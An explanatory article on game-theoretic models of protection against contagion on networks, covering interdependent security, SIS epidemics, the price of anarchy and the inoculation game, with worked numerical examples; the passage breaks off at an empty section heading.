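# Protection games on networks: why selfish nodes under-invest against contagion and how penalties can correct it

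## Why nodes leave protection to others

Protection games model networks in which each node chooses whether to pay for a safeguard against something that spreads between nodes, such as a computer virus or influenza. Each node pays the full cost of its safeguard, but part of the benefit goes to the nodes it would otherwise have infected. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these models to work out how far selfish choices fall short of what would be best for the network, and what fee or subsidy would close the gap.

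The ideas come from the economics of vaccination, research on computer worms, and work on airline security. The economists Kunreuther and Heal (2003) named the problem "interdependent security" in their work on airlines, *Interdependent Security*, and researchers still use the name. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies "interdependent security games" to firms that share computing infrastructure or suppliers, and to people who take precautions in an epidemic.

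In an office network, for example, the owner of a computer can buy software that blocks attacks from outside, but the computer still has to accept traffic from the other machines. A hacker who gets into a colleague's unprotected machine can often reach all the others from there. An owner who expects colleagues to go without the software therefore expects less protection for the money, and may decide not to buy it.

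With influenza, by contrast, a vaccinated person cannot catch the disease (if the vaccine works perfectly) and so cannot pass it on. The vaccine is therefore worth a good deal to a person when hardly anyone else has had it, but nothing when everyone else has, because there is nobody left to catch influenza from. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if the vaccine is cheap and the risk high, some people end up getting vaccinated and the others rely on them.

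### The terms

A *node* is one decision-maker in the network, such as a person, a computer or a firm. *Protection* is any action, at a cost C, by which a node lowers its risk of infection. The *restoring cost* H is what a node loses by being infected, including the expense of returning to working order. In the simplest games, each node either protects itself or doesn't. In others, including those that Nowrouzi and colleagues study, each node chooses how much effort to put into protection.

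An *externality* is the part of a choice's cost or benefit that falls on others. Protection usually has a positive externality, and going unprotected a negative one, because a protected node is less likely to infect its neighbours.

A *Nash equilibrium*, or selfish outcome, is a set of choices from which no node gains by changing its own choice alone. It is a prediction of what self-interested nodes will settle on, which may not be a good outcome. The *social optimum* is the set of choices with the lowest total cost of protection and infection across all nodes. Because only the total counts, the optimum may require some nodes to buy protection that mainly helps others.

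The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. It equals 1 when even the worst equilibrium is socially optimal, and a value of 2 means that selfish choices can lead to twice the optimal total cost.

### A game for two

Kunreuther and Heal began with the example of checked baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but, in their account, has no time to screen bags transferred from other carriers' flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 travelled this way. Somebody checked it in at Malta, and it went through Frankfurt and London without inspection. In their game, protection therefore stops only direct harm, not harm passed on by the partner.

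Two identical players each decide once, without communicating, whether to protect themselves. Both know all the probabilities and prices, and both care only about their own expected cost. An unprotected player suffers direct harm with probability p and passes harm to the other player with probability q, whether or not the other is protected. Either kind of harm causes a loss of H. Suffering both causes no further loss because, for example, a plane can be destroyed only once.

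With Kunreuther and Heal's illustrative figures of p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and H = 1,000, and a protection price of C = 210, the expected costs are as follows.

- If both protect, each pays C = 210 and faces no risk.
- If one protects alone, it pays 210 and still faces the partner's risk, qH = 100, which makes 310. The unprotected partner faces only its own direct risk, pH = 200.
- If neither protects, each expects to lose 200 from direct harm. Harm from the partner adds to the bill only in the 80 per cent of cases in which direct harm has not already struck, so it contributes (1 − p)qH = 80, and the total is 280.

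| A player's own expected cost | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Player protects | 210 | 310 |
| Player does not protect | 200 | 280 |

Each player's expected cost is lower without protection, whatever the partner does. It is 200 rather than 210 if the partner is protected, and 280 rather than 310 if the partner is not. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for neither player to protect, which gives each an expected cost of 280, although it would be 210 if both protected.

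Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand would not help, because a player who believed the partner's promise to protect would still save 10 by going without protection. Together, the players lose 560 at the equilibrium and would lose 420 at the social optimum, so the price of anarchy is 560/420, or about 1.33.

The externality accounts for the whole gap. Suppose one player has already protected and the other is deciding whether to. Protection would cost the second player 210 and save it 200, a net loss of 10. It would also save the first player an expected 100, which the second player ignores. Counting both players, protection would bring a net gain of 90. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) proves, based on the same externality, that financial institutions running linked AI agents spend too little on prevention.

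The dilemma arises when the price of protection is between 200 and 280. In that range, the two players would be better off if both bought protection, but neither gains by buying it, whatever the other does. Above 280, protecting both would cost more than the harm it prevents, so leaving both exposed is better. Between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria, one with both players protected and one with neither, as in Kunreuther and Heal's own example, where the price is 185. Below 180, each player protects out of self-interest alone.

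A *designer*, meaning whoever can set charges for the network, such as its operator or a government, could impose a fee F on any player who does not protect. The bottom row of the table then becomes 200 + F and 280 + F. A fee above 10 makes joint protection an equilibrium, because a player whose partner is protected then does better by protecting too. But the players can still both remain unprotected if the fee is too low. With a fee of 20, two unprotected players would each bear 300, more than before the fee, but neither would switch because protecting alone would mean bearing 310. Once the fee exceeds 30, each player bears less by protecting, whatever the partner does, so joint protection is the only equilibrium. Nobody then pays the fee, and each player bears 210 instead of the original 280.

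In general, Kunreuther and Heal's condition for the higher of these two levels is F > C − p(H − X), where X is the expected harm that a protected player still suffers from unprotected others. Here X is 100, so the formula gives 210 − 0.2 × 900 = 30. The term p(H − X) is what protection is worth to a player when nobody else has it. Harm from others lowers this value because a player who has paid for protection sometimes suffers the loss anyway.

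### More players, and a different kind of protection

The number of players matters a great deal in some settings but hardly at all in airline baggage screening. A bag containing a bomb can reach only one other airline, which an appendix from the National Academies, drawing on later work by Heal and Kunreuther, compares to the children's game of pass the parcel. The more airlines there are, the less likely each one is to receive the bag. With the figures above and ten airlines, none of them screening, screening is worth 180.9 to an airline, compared with 180 when there are two.

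A virus on one computer, by contrast, can reach every other machine on the network. For n computers, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for the value of protection when none of the others has it reduces to pH(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the same figures, this is 180 for two computers, about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. A single owner in a large, wholly unprotected network therefore has almost no reason to be the first to buy protection, even at a modest price, and the fee that would make protection the only equilibrium rises from 30 towards the full 210.

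This bleak result depends on the assumption that protection stops only direct harm. A good vaccine also stops the harm that others would pass on. Suppose protection in the two-player game did the same and nothing else changed. A protected player would pay 210 and face no risk, whatever the partner did. An unprotected player would still expect to lose 200 if the partner was protected and 280 if not. Each player would therefore do better to protect if the partner did not, and to go without if the partner did, so exactly one would end up protected.

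Economists call choices *strategic complements* when protection by others makes one's own more worthwhile, as in the baggage game, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes one's own less worthwhile, as with vaccination. In this small example of substitutes, free riding does not hurt the pair as a whole, since their total cost is 410 when one player protects and 420 when both do. Leaving protection to others therefore does not always lead to too little protection, and whether it does has to be worked out case by case.

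### How infection spreads: the SIS model

The two-player game takes p and q as given. On a larger network, the chance of catching an infection from a neighbour depends on how likely that neighbour is to be infected, which depends on the neighbour's own neighbours, and so on. Games on such networks therefore need a model of the epidemic, commonly the SIS model.

SIS stands for susceptible, infected, susceptible. A susceptible node can catch the infection from an infected neighbour. An infected node recovers after a while and is immediately susceptible again. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, give norovirus as a disease that reinfects people in this way and measles as one that, with rare exceptions, does not. The model also suits a computer whose owner cleans it and reconnects it to the same network without fixing the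 weakness.

An infected node infects each susceptible neighbour at the *infection rate* β and recovers at the *recovery rate* δ. Both events happen at random times. If β is 0.1 per day and δ is 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average, and on each of those days a susceptible neighbour has roughly a one in ten chance of catching it. The long-run outcome depends on the ratio τ = β/δ, here 0.5, which is the average number of times an infected node would transmit along a single link before recovering.

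An exact treatment has to follow every combination of infected and susceptible nodes, and N nodes have 2ᴺ combinations, which for fifty nodes is about a thousand million million. Researchers therefore simplify. They follow only each node's own probability of infection, vᵢ for node i, and assume that the infections of neighbouring nodes are statistically independent. This is the *mean-field approximation*. Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues (2014), in *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks*, who build a protection game on it, write it as

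dvᵢ/dt = β(1 − vᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ − δvᵢ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 if they do not. The sum is the expected number of infected neighbours. The first term on the right is the rate at which node i picks up infection, which it can do only while susceptible, hence the factor 1 − vᵢ. The second is the rate at which it recovers. The independence assumption sits in the product of 1 − vᵢ and vⱼ, which stands in for the probability that i is susceptible and j infected at the same moment.

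When infection and recovery balance, the left-hand side is zero. The equation then always has a solution in which no node is infected. If τ is high enough, it also has a second solution, in which infection persists at a steady level. The value of τ above which this second solution exists is the *epidemic threshold*, and below it an infection dies out by itself. Under the mean-field approximation, the threshold equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, which tends to be larger when the network has more links. If every node has d neighbours, the eigenvalue is d and the threshold is 1/d.

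An SIS infection on a finite network always dies out eventually, because at some point every infected node happens to recover before passing it on. Above the threshold, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network, so modellers treat the infection as permanent.

The mean-field approximation overstates infection. Infected nodes cluster, since each caught the infection from a neighbour and may have passed it to others, so an infected node tends to have neighbours it cannot infect because they are already infected. The approximation ignores this clustering because it treats the states of neighbouring nodes as independent. *On bounding exact models of epidemic spread on networks* (Simon and Kiss, 2017) proves that, from the same starting point, the mean-field probability of infection is never below the true one, for any node at any time. *Epidemic processes in complex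 networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014), a review of the field, sets out a proof that the mean-field threshold is never above the true one.

The mean-field error can be large on sparse networks. For random networks in which every node has three neighbours, the mean-field threshold is 1/3, but Cantwell and Moore's simulations put the real one at about 0.545. At τ = 0.5, the mean-field calculation therefore predicts that a third of all nodes are infected at any moment, when the infection would actually die out. The gap narrows as nodes have more neighbours, and Simon and Kiss report that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N on a network in which every node links to every other. A protection game based on the approximation overstates nodes' reason to protect themselves, and its results are more reliable on dense networks than on sparse ones.

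In the game of Trajanovski and colleagues, a node either pays C for protection, after which it can neither catch nor spread the infection, or goes unprotected and bears H times its long-run probability of infection. Their formula for a fully linked network of n unprotected nodes puts that probability at 1 − 1/(τ(n − 1)), provided τ is above the threshold. With 101 such nodes, τ = 0.02 and a restoring cost H of 1,000, each node is infected half the time and bears 500. If one node buys protection, it saves its own 500. The probability of infection for each of the other hundred falls from 50 per cent to about 49.5, which saves each of them about 5 and all of them together about 505. Slightly more than half of the benefit therefore goes to other nodes. At a price of 600, no node in this network would buy protection, although the first purchase would save the network as a whole about 1,005.

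## Writing down the game and finding the selfish outcome

To predict how much protection the nodes in a network will buy, an analyst has to specify who decides, what protection does, how much protection and infection each cost, and how the infection spreads. The prediction depends on these choices. For example, if protection makes infections shorter, even a network of two nodes can have infinitely many equilibria, but if it prevents infection altogether, a fully linked network, whatever its size, has only one possible number of protected nodes at equilibrium.

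### Specifying the game

Most models assume that every node decides for itself and minimises its own expected cost, but they differ in how much a node knows. On an irregular network, a node can work out its exact risk only if it knows the whole map of links, which is unrealistic for the owner of a home computer. Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Choice of Curing Rates Against Networked SIS Epidemics by Human Decision-Makers*, assume instead that a node knows only how many links it has and how common each number of links is. All nodes with the same number of links then make the same choice. This assumption is more believable for a large network, but it treats a node's neighbours as a random draw, so it ignores the lower risk of a node whose neighbours are unusually careful.

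Modelers have four main options for what protection does. The simplest is full immunity, which Trajanovski and colleagues choose, arguing that antivirus packages are accurate and up to date. It suits a patch that closes the only hole a worm uses, or a vaccine that blocks transmission. It also makes the mathematics much easier, because the analyst can remove protected nodes and their links and follow the infection only among the remaining nodes.

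Partial immunity is more realistic for masks, or for a vaccine that sometimes fails. Satapathi and Hota (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, study a large population whose members choose whether to adopt such protection. With partial immunity, the analyst must estimate how effective the protection is and track infection among both protected and unprotected nodes.

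Protection can also speed up recovery. For example, a firm that cannot keep every virus out can still decide how often to scan its machines and how quickly to clean them.

The last option is to have fewer contacts. In *Designing virus-resistant, high-performance networks* (Trajanovski, Kuipers and colleagues, 2017), each node chooses which links to install, weighing their cost and the risk of infection against the benefit of short routes to other nodes. *Networks and Games*, a set of lecture slides by Hayel (2019), describes a simpler version in which every node must be able to reach every other. Any equilibrium network is then a tree, so losing any link would split it in two. This kind of model suits people who stay at home during an epidemic, but the analyst has to put a value on the contacts they give up.

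*Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* contrasts installing a patch, which is permanent, with measures that users can later revoke, such as background scanning, traffic filters or disconnecting from the network. Users tend to switch the revocable measures on when infection is high and off when it is low. A single decision is a reasonable model for patching, but revocable measures need a model that tracks behaviour and infection together over time.

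A yes-or-no safeguard has a single price C, and an adjustable one has a price per unit. To calculate the expected cost of infection, Trajanovski and colleagues multiply H, the cost of being infected, by a node's long-run probability of infection, which Hayel defines as the share of time the node spends infected. H is therefore the loss from being infected all the time, and it has to cover the same period as C. If C is the price of a one-year licence, H is the cost of a year's continuous infection. This works for losses that grow with downtime, but it works poorly for a stolen database, where the first infection does all the damage.

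The games in this section describe how infection spreads using the SIS model under the mean-field approximation. Van Mieghem and Omic (2013), in *In-homogeneous Virus Spread in Networks*, extend this model to nodes that differ in how fast they infect others and how fast they recover. They report that the approximation is remarkably accurate overall but least accurate near the epidemic threshold, which is a drawback here because the social optimum often lies at the threshold.

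### When nodes choose how fast to recover

Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem (2009), in *Protecting Against Network Infections*, combined the SIS model with a game in which each node i picks its own recovery rate δᵢ, from zero upwards, to minimise

cᵢδᵢ + vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the node's long-run probability of infection. The infection rate β and the loss from being infected all the time both equal 1, so cᵢ is the price of a unit of recovery relative to that loss. It is low for a firm with valuable data and high for a home user. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Epidemics in Networks* (Omić, 2010), sets out the results in detail.

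A node that spends nothing in this game never recovers and ends up permanently infected however much its neighbours spend, so complete free riding is impossible. If every node's price is 1 or more, the only equilibrium is for nobody to spend anything and for the whole network to stay infected. A node with d links is certain to buy some protection if its price is below 1/d, which is 0.1 for a node with ten links. This threshold is lower for well-connected nodes because their neighbours can reinfect them faster, so each unit of recovery keeps them healthy for less time.

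With two linked nodes, the game can be solved by hand. The first node's probability of infection is (1 − δ₁δ₂)/(1 + δ₁) when δ₁δ₂ is below 1, and zero otherwise. If both nodes face the same price c, the first node's best choice while the infection persists satisfies c(1 + δ₁)² = 1 + δ₂. The second node's condition is the same with the labels swapped, so both choose δ = 1/c − 1. At c = 0.8, each node recovers at a rate of 0.25, is infected three-quarters of the time, and bears 0.2 for protection plus 0.75 for infection, a total of 0.95. If both chose a rate of 1, the infection would die out and each would bear only 0.8. The price of anarchy is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19.

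The equation for the best choice also shows that a node invests more in protection when its partner does, because a quick recovery is worth more if the partner is less likely to reinfect it. So above the threshold, the two choices are strategic complements.

If c is below 0.5, the two nodes choose enough protection to eliminate the infection, and there are infinitely many equilibria. At c = 0.2, for example, both can choose a rate of 1, at a cost of 0.2 each, or one can choose 1.6 and the other 0.625, at costs of 0.32 and 0.125. The first node can't gain by lowering its rate, because the infection would return and cost it more than it saved on protection.

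For larger networks, Omić limits how bad the equilibrium can be when it lies at the threshold. No node will spend more than 1, since it can bear a cost of exactly 1 by doing nothing, so its recovery rate is at most 1/cᵢ. Eliminating the infection as cheaply as possible takes a total recovery rate equal to the sum of all nodes' numbers of links. The price of anarchy is therefore at most Σ(1/cᵢ)/Σdᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of links of node i. (The theorem as printed also divides by the average price, which does not follow from the argument.)

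This limit is loose. For two nodes at c = 0.2, the limit is 5, but the worst equilibrium costs only about 1.17 times the optimum. At c = 0.01, the limit is 100, but the true ratio is about 4.8. The true ratio still rises as protection gets cheaper, because one node can then end up providing nearly all the protection.

It is less clear that an equilibrium exists on every network. The proof by Omic and colleagues assumes that a node's probability of infection is a convex function of its own recovery rate, meaning that each further unit of recovery helps less than the one before. Hota and Sundaram write that later work, by Van Mieghem and Omic, found that this does not hold in general. That work does prove convexity in a node's own rate, but only on the condition that the other nodes' rates "are the same", which could mean that they stay fixed or that they equal one another. Hota and Sundaram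 avoid the problem by proving that an equilibrium exists in their coarser model, where nodes with the same number of links are treated as one.

### A yes-or-no choice on a fully linked network

Trajanovski and colleagues fix the recovery rate and let each node decide only whether to buy full immunity. An unprotected node still recovers from each infection, and if enough other nodes are immune, it can free ride on their protection and avoid infection altogether.

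Their simplest network links every node to every other, like the machines on a small office network. If n of the N nodes are unprotected, those n are also all linked to one another, so they all have the same probability of infection v. In the long run, the rate at which a node becomes infected must equal the rate at which it recovers:

β(1 − v)(n − 1)v = δv

Either v is zero or both sides can be divided by δv, which gives τ(n − 1)(1 − v) = 1, where τ = β/δ. Hence

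v(n) = 1 − 1/(τ(n − 1))

whenever τ(n − 1) is above 1. Otherwise the infection dies out and v(n) = 0. The more nodes go unprotected, the higher the risk for each of them, so protection choices in this game are strategic substitutes.

At an equilibrium with n\* unprotected nodes, two conditions must hold. An unprotected node must not want to buy protection, so its expected loss Hv(n\*) can be at most C. A protected node must not want to drop its protection. If it did, there would be n\* + 1 unprotected nodes, so Hv(n\* + 1) must be at least C. Together, these give

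v(n\*) ≤ C/H ≤ v(n\* + 1)

Because v rises with n, only one value of n\* satisfies both conditions, apart from exact ties. If C is below H, n\* is the smaller of N and 1/((1 − C/H)τ) rounded up to a whole number. If C is H or more, nobody buys protection, because even constant infection would cost no more than protection.

With 101 nodes, τ = 0.03, C = 0.4 and H = 1, the formula gives 1/(0.6 × 0.03) = 55.6, so 56 nodes stay unprotected and 45 buy protection. Each unprotected node is infected 39.4 per cent of the time and expects to lose 0.394, slightly less than the 0.4 price of protection. A protected node that gave up its protection would expect to lose 0.405, which is slightly above that price. The total cost is 45 × 0.4 + 56 × 0.394, or about 40.1.

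Trajanovski and colleagues also show that selfish nodes will reach this point if they revise their choices one at a time. Their proof uses a *potential function*, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as the cost of whichever node is switching. Here it is

Φ(n) = C(N − n) + H[v(2) + v(3) + … + v(n)]

When a node drops its protection and the number unprotected rises from n to n + 1, Φ changes by Hv(n + 1) − C, the node's new expected loss minus the price it no longer pays. Every switch that benefits the node making it therefore lowers Φ. Since Φ has finitely many values, the switching has to stop, and it stops at the minimum of Φ, which is the equilibrium.

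Φ counts each unprotected node's expected loss when it dropped out. Unlike the total cost, it leaves out the extra risk that its dropping out created for nodes that were already unprotected. As the number of unprotected nodes rises from 34 to 56, Φ falls from 26.8 to 23.2, while the total cost rises from 26.8 to 40.1.

### The social optimum, and what free riding uses up

At the network's optimum, no more than 34 nodes are unprotected. For infection to hold steady, each infected node must on average infect exactly one other before it recovers. It transmits along each link about τ times in that period, so there must be about 1/τ healthy unprotected nodes for it to infect. With τ = 0.03, that is about 34, whether 35 nodes are unprotected or all 101. Each unprotected node beyond 34 therefore adds about one infected node to the total. Leaving it unprotected saves the protection cost of 0.4 but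 adds about 1 in infection costs, which raises the network's total cost.

Below that number there is no lasting infection, and each further unprotected node reduces the total cost by 0.4. The optimum is therefore to leave 34 nodes unprotected and protect the other 67, at a total cost of 67 × 0.4 = 26.8. Trajanovski and colleagues round the threshold number, 34.3, up to 35, but leaving 35 nodes unprotected would raise the total to about 27.1. The price of anarchy is 40.1/26.8, or about 1.5.

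Selfish nodes buy less protection than a central planner would choose. In *Complete game-theoretic characterization of SIS epidemics protection strategies*, an earlier version of the work, Hayel, Trajanovski and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since players who distrust one another might be expected to buy more.

The optimum isn't stable, because any of the 67 protected nodes can gain by dropping its protection. The first to do so saves 0.4 and takes on an expected loss of only 0.02, a net gain of 0.38. But it also brings the infection back, which gives each of the 34 nodes that were already unprotected an expected loss of about 0.02, or 0.67 in all. Each later node to drop out gains a little less. The last one raises the number of unprotected nodes from 55 to 56, gains only 0.006 and increases the others' total expected loss by 0.62.

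At equilibrium, nearly all the benefit of free riding is gone. Nodes keep dropping protection until being unprotected costs almost as much as being protected, so every node bears a cost of about C. With 45 nodes protected and 56 unprotected, the average cost is 0.397 per node, barely below the 0.4 each would bear if all 101 bought protection. The network's total cost is about 40, compared with 67.3 if nobody were protected.

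At the optimum, the average cost is 0.265. A protected node still has a cost of 0.4, so the whole improvement goes to the 34 unprotected nodes, which have no cost and face no lasting infection. The best outcome for the network is therefore also much more unequal than the selfish one, and a designer who wants to achieve it has to consider which nodes should go unprotected.

The selfish outcome never eliminates the infection in this game, because no node would keep investing in protection against an infection it could no longer catch. *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* (2017) reports a similar result for networks whose nodes have different numbers of links. The infection persists at every equilibrium unless nodes recover quickly enough for it to die out without any vaccination.

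The figure of 34 is less certain than the figure of 56 because it lies at the threshold, where the mean-field approximation is least accurate. The approximation overstates infection, so the true optimum probably leaves somewhat more than 34 nodes unprotected and has a cost below 26.8.

### Which nodes pay

The equilibrium determines how many nodes buy protection but not which ones. Any 45 of the 101 could be the buyers, and because the nodes are identical, they have no obvious way to decide among themselves.

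They could each decide at random. In a *mixed equilibrium*, every node buys protection with the same probability p, chosen so that protection and going without have the same expected cost. Trajanovski and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such p. If everyone else buys protection, going without costs nothing. If nobody else does, it costs Hv(N), which is 0.667 in the example and so more than C. The expected cost of going without falls steadily as p rises, so it equals C at just one point. They approximate this point by treating the number of unprotected nodes as if it always equalled its average, which gives

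p = 1 − H/(τ(H − C)(N − 1))

In the example, p is about 0.44, and on average about 56 nodes go unprotected, as before. Each node's expected cost is now C, because it is indifferent between going unprotected and paying C for certain. The expected total is therefore 101 × 0.4 = 40.4, slightly more than the 40.1 of the ordinary equilibrium, because chance sometimes leaves too many nodes unprotected and sometimes too few. This difference matters only in very small networks. With eight nodes and different costs, Trajanovski and colleagues find that the ordinary equilibrium's total cost is about 2 per cent lower.

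Nodes can also learn from experience. Trajanovski and colleagues suppose that protection lasts for a fixed time, like a software licence, after which each node chooses again. Every node keeps its own probability of buying and updates it in each round:

1. It buys protection with its current probability p.
2. It observes its cost, which is C if it bought and H times its probability of infection if it did not.
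3. It divides this cost by C + H, which gives a number s between 0 and 1.
4. It moves p towards 1 if it bought, or towards 0 if it did not, by a fraction b(1 − s) of the remaining distance, where b is a small learning rate.

A cheap choice thus moves the probability further than an expensive one. (The published rule has s in place of 1 − s, which would reward expensive choices and contradicts the equation that the authors derive from it.)

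Suppose that b = 0.1, p = 0.5 and 70 of the 101 nodes are unprotected, which is too many for an equilibrium. If a node bought protection, its probability of buying again rises to 0.536. If it did not, its cost is 0.517 and its probability of buying falls to 0.468. The rise is larger than the fall, so over many rounds nodes drift towards buying. When too few nodes are unprotected, they drift away from buying.

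This process ends at an ordinary equilibrium rather than the mixed one, so each node eventually either always buys protection or never does. In a 15-node simulation, the number of unprotected nodes settled at the predicted eight after a few rounds.

A node can follow this rule without knowing the network, as long as it knows its own cost. Because that cost has to reflect the node's long-run risk, Trajanovski and colleagues assume that the infection settles to a steady level between rounds of decisions. They consider this realistic if people buy antivirus software much less often than viruses spread. Real owners also see only whether they were infected, so someone who escaped infection for a year by luck might conclude that the risk was zero.

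### More contagious infections

There is a simple approximation for the price of anarchy in this game. If at least some nodes buy protection, the selfish total is about NC, because everyone bears about C. At the optimum, all but about 1 + 1/τ nodes buy protection. Dividing one total by the other gives roughly

price of anarchy ≈ 1/(1 − 1/(τ(N − 1)))

The outer denominator is v(N), the probability of infection when nobody is protected. In the example this is two-thirds, so the approximation gives 1.5. Trajanovski and colleagues also prove an upper bound, 1/(1 − (1 + 1/τ)/N), which is 1.51 here.

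As the infection becomes more contagious, v(N) and the price of anarchy both get closer to 1. The table shows exact results for 101 nodes with C = 0.4 and H = 1.

| τ | Unprotected at equilibrium | Total cost at equilibrium | Unprotected at optimum | Total cost at optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 101 | 20.2 | 81 | 8.0 | 2.53 |
| 0.02 | 84 | 40.2 | 51 | 20.0 | 2.01 |
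| 0.03 | 56 | 40.1 | 34 | 26.8 | 1.49 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 40.2 | 21 | 32.0 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 40.0 | 11 | 36.0 | 1.11 |

From τ = 0.02 upwards, the selfish total hardly changes but the optimal total rises, so the price of anarchy falls. The optimal total rises because a more contagious infection can persist among fewer nodes, which means even a perfect planner has to protect nearly everyone.

In the top row, the infection is so mild that nobody buys protection. The price of anarchy is then close to H/C, which is 2.5 here. The approximation would give 5, twice the true value, because each node bears only 0.2 rather than 0.4. Selfish choices therefore do the most damage, relative to the optimum, when the infection is mild enough for every node to ignore. The largest gap in total cost in the table, however, is 20.2, at τ = 0.02, where 17 nodes buy protection and 50 should.

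## Measuring the shortfall on uneven networks

On a fully linked network, only the number of protected nodes matters, because all nodes are connected in the same way. Most networks are less even. Protecting the server that carries all of an office's traffic does far more good than protecting one laptop, so the harm from selfish choices depends on which nodes buy protection as well as how many do.

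### The inoculation game

The computer scientists James Aspnes, Kevin Chang and Aleksandr Yampolskiy devised the *inoculation game* for networks of any shape. As DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023) describe it in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, each of n nodes either buys full immunity at a price C or stays unprotected. A virus then starts at a random node. If that node is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise, the virus infects it and every other node it can reach without passing through a protected one. Each infected node incurs a loss L from this single outbreak, whereas H in the SIS games is the loss from being infected all the time.

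Transmission never fails in this game, and no node recovers in time to break a chain of infection. These assumptions fit a fast computer worm better than influenza. They also make the game simple to analyse, because all that matters is which unprotected nodes can still reach one another.

Protected nodes divide the others into *clusters*, within which every node can reach every other. A node in a cluster of k nodes becomes infected if the virus starts anywhere in the cluster, which has a probability of k/n. It therefore expects to lose Lk/n, and it gains by buying protection if this is more than C, or in other words if

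k > Cn/L

For a node that already has protection, k is the size of the cluster it would join by giving the protection up. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no cluster is larger than Cn/L and every protected node would join a cluster of at least that size if it gave up its protection. A node for which k is exactly Cn/L is indifferent between having protection and going without.

A cluster of k nodes, each expecting to lose Lk/n, adds Lk²/n to the total cost. The network's total cost is therefore C times the number of protected nodes, plus L/n times the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Because the cluster sizes are squared, cutting a large cluster in half saves much more than removing one node from its edge.

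### A star with a good and a bad equilibrium

Suppose 100 nodes form a star, with one hub linked to 99 outer nodes and no other links. Let L = 100 and C = 99, so that Cn/L = 99 and a node in a cluster of k nodes has an expected loss of k.

If one outer node buys protection, the other 99 nodes form a single cluster. Each expects to lose 99, so none gains by paying 99 for protection. The protected node keeps paying because it would otherwise be in a cluster of 100. This is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 99 + 99 × 99 = 9,900.

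If the hub buys protection instead, the outer nodes are cut off from one another and each expects to lose only 1. The hub would expect to lose 100 without protection, so it keeps its protection. This is also an equilibrium, and its total cost of 99 + 99 × 1 = 198 is the social optimum. The worst equilibrium therefore costs 50 times as much as the best one, although exactly one node buys protection in each.

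The bad equilibrium is more likely if the first node to buy protection is chosen at random. When no node has protection, each expects to lose 100 and would gain 1 by buying it. The first buyer is an outer node 99 times out of 100, and after that no other node gains by buying.

A designer could correct this by getting the hub to buy protection once. The hub's own cost would stay at 99, but the 98 unprotected outer nodes would each save 98, or 9,604 in all. The outer node that had bought protection would then drop it, and the hub would keep paying out of self-interest, so no permanent subsidy would be needed.

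The example doesn't depend on the hub being indifferent. At a price of 99.5, both outcomes are still equilibria and the ratio is still about 50, but the hub would need a payment of more than 0.5 to switch. Nor does a much lower price remove the bad equilibrium:

| Price C | Protected nodes in the worst equilibrium | Its total cost | Total cost with only the hub protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
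| 99 | 1 outer node | 9,900 | 198 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 outer nodes | 5,000 | 149 | 34 |
| 10 | 90 outer nodes | 1,000 | 109 | 9 |

At a price of 10, nodes in the bad equilibrium buy 90 times as much protection as the optimum requires, and in the wrong places.

Moving one node works on the star because the best equilibrium is also the optimum. On a ring of 100 nodes, with C = 99 and L = 100 as before, the optimum is to protect every tenth node, which costs 1,800 in total. But any of those ten nodes could save 80 by dropping its protection, because it would then be in a cluster of only 19. At any equilibrium, at most two nodes are protected and the total cost is between 5,000 and 9,900. In *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, Collins (2011) proves that the cost of every equilibrium on a ring grows in proportion to n, while the optimal cost grows only in proportion to √n, and proposes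 letting nodes pay towards one another's protection. Without some lasting incentive of this kind, nodes would start dropping their protection even if a designer moved the ring to its optimum.

### How the gap depends on the number of links

The star has such a large gap because its hub has so many links. DiCicco and colleagues prove that if no node has more than Δ links, the price of anarchy is at most on the order of √(nΔ).

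They start from the fact that protecting a node with Δ links can create at most Δ clusters. Protecting g nodes therefore leaves at most gΔ clusters, and the expected loss is lowest if these are all the same size. With C and L both set to 1 for simplicity, the total cost is at least about g + n/(gΔ). This is smallest when g = √(n/Δ), so the optimal cost is at least about 2√(n/Δ). At equilibrium, no node bears a cost of more than 1, so the total is at most n. Dividing this by the optimal cost gives a price of anarchy of at most about √(nΔ)/2.

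For 100 nodes, this limit is about 50 for a star, where one node links to all the others, 10 if no node has more than four links, and 7 if none has more than two. The star reaches its limit almost exactly, and a ring, where every node has two links, comes fairly close at 5.5. DiCicco and colleagues also show that no limit based only on n and Δ could be of a lower order. They take a network in which every node has Δ links and replace each link with a long chain of extra nodes. Protecting the relatively few original nodes then breaks the network into many short chains.

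Many networks have a much smaller gap than one would expect from their busiest node. On a square grid, the price of anarchy grows only with the cube root of n. On large random networks whose nodes average more than one link each, it stays below a constant however large the network. No small set of nodes holds such a network together, so even a central planner has to protect a substantial share of the nodes or accept widespread infection. A low price of anarchy can therefore mean that even the best outcome is poor.

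The gap also depends on how easily the infection spreads. If a node becomes infected only when at least two of its neighbours are, and the virus starts at two nodes, an outer node on the star can never catch it from the hub. The star's price of anarchy then stays below a fixed number as the star grows. But a network with two hubs, linked to each other and to all the other nodes, still has a large gap. With 100 nodes and C equal to L, nobody buying protection is an equilibrium, and it costs about 25 times as much as protecting the two hubs.

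### Two groups

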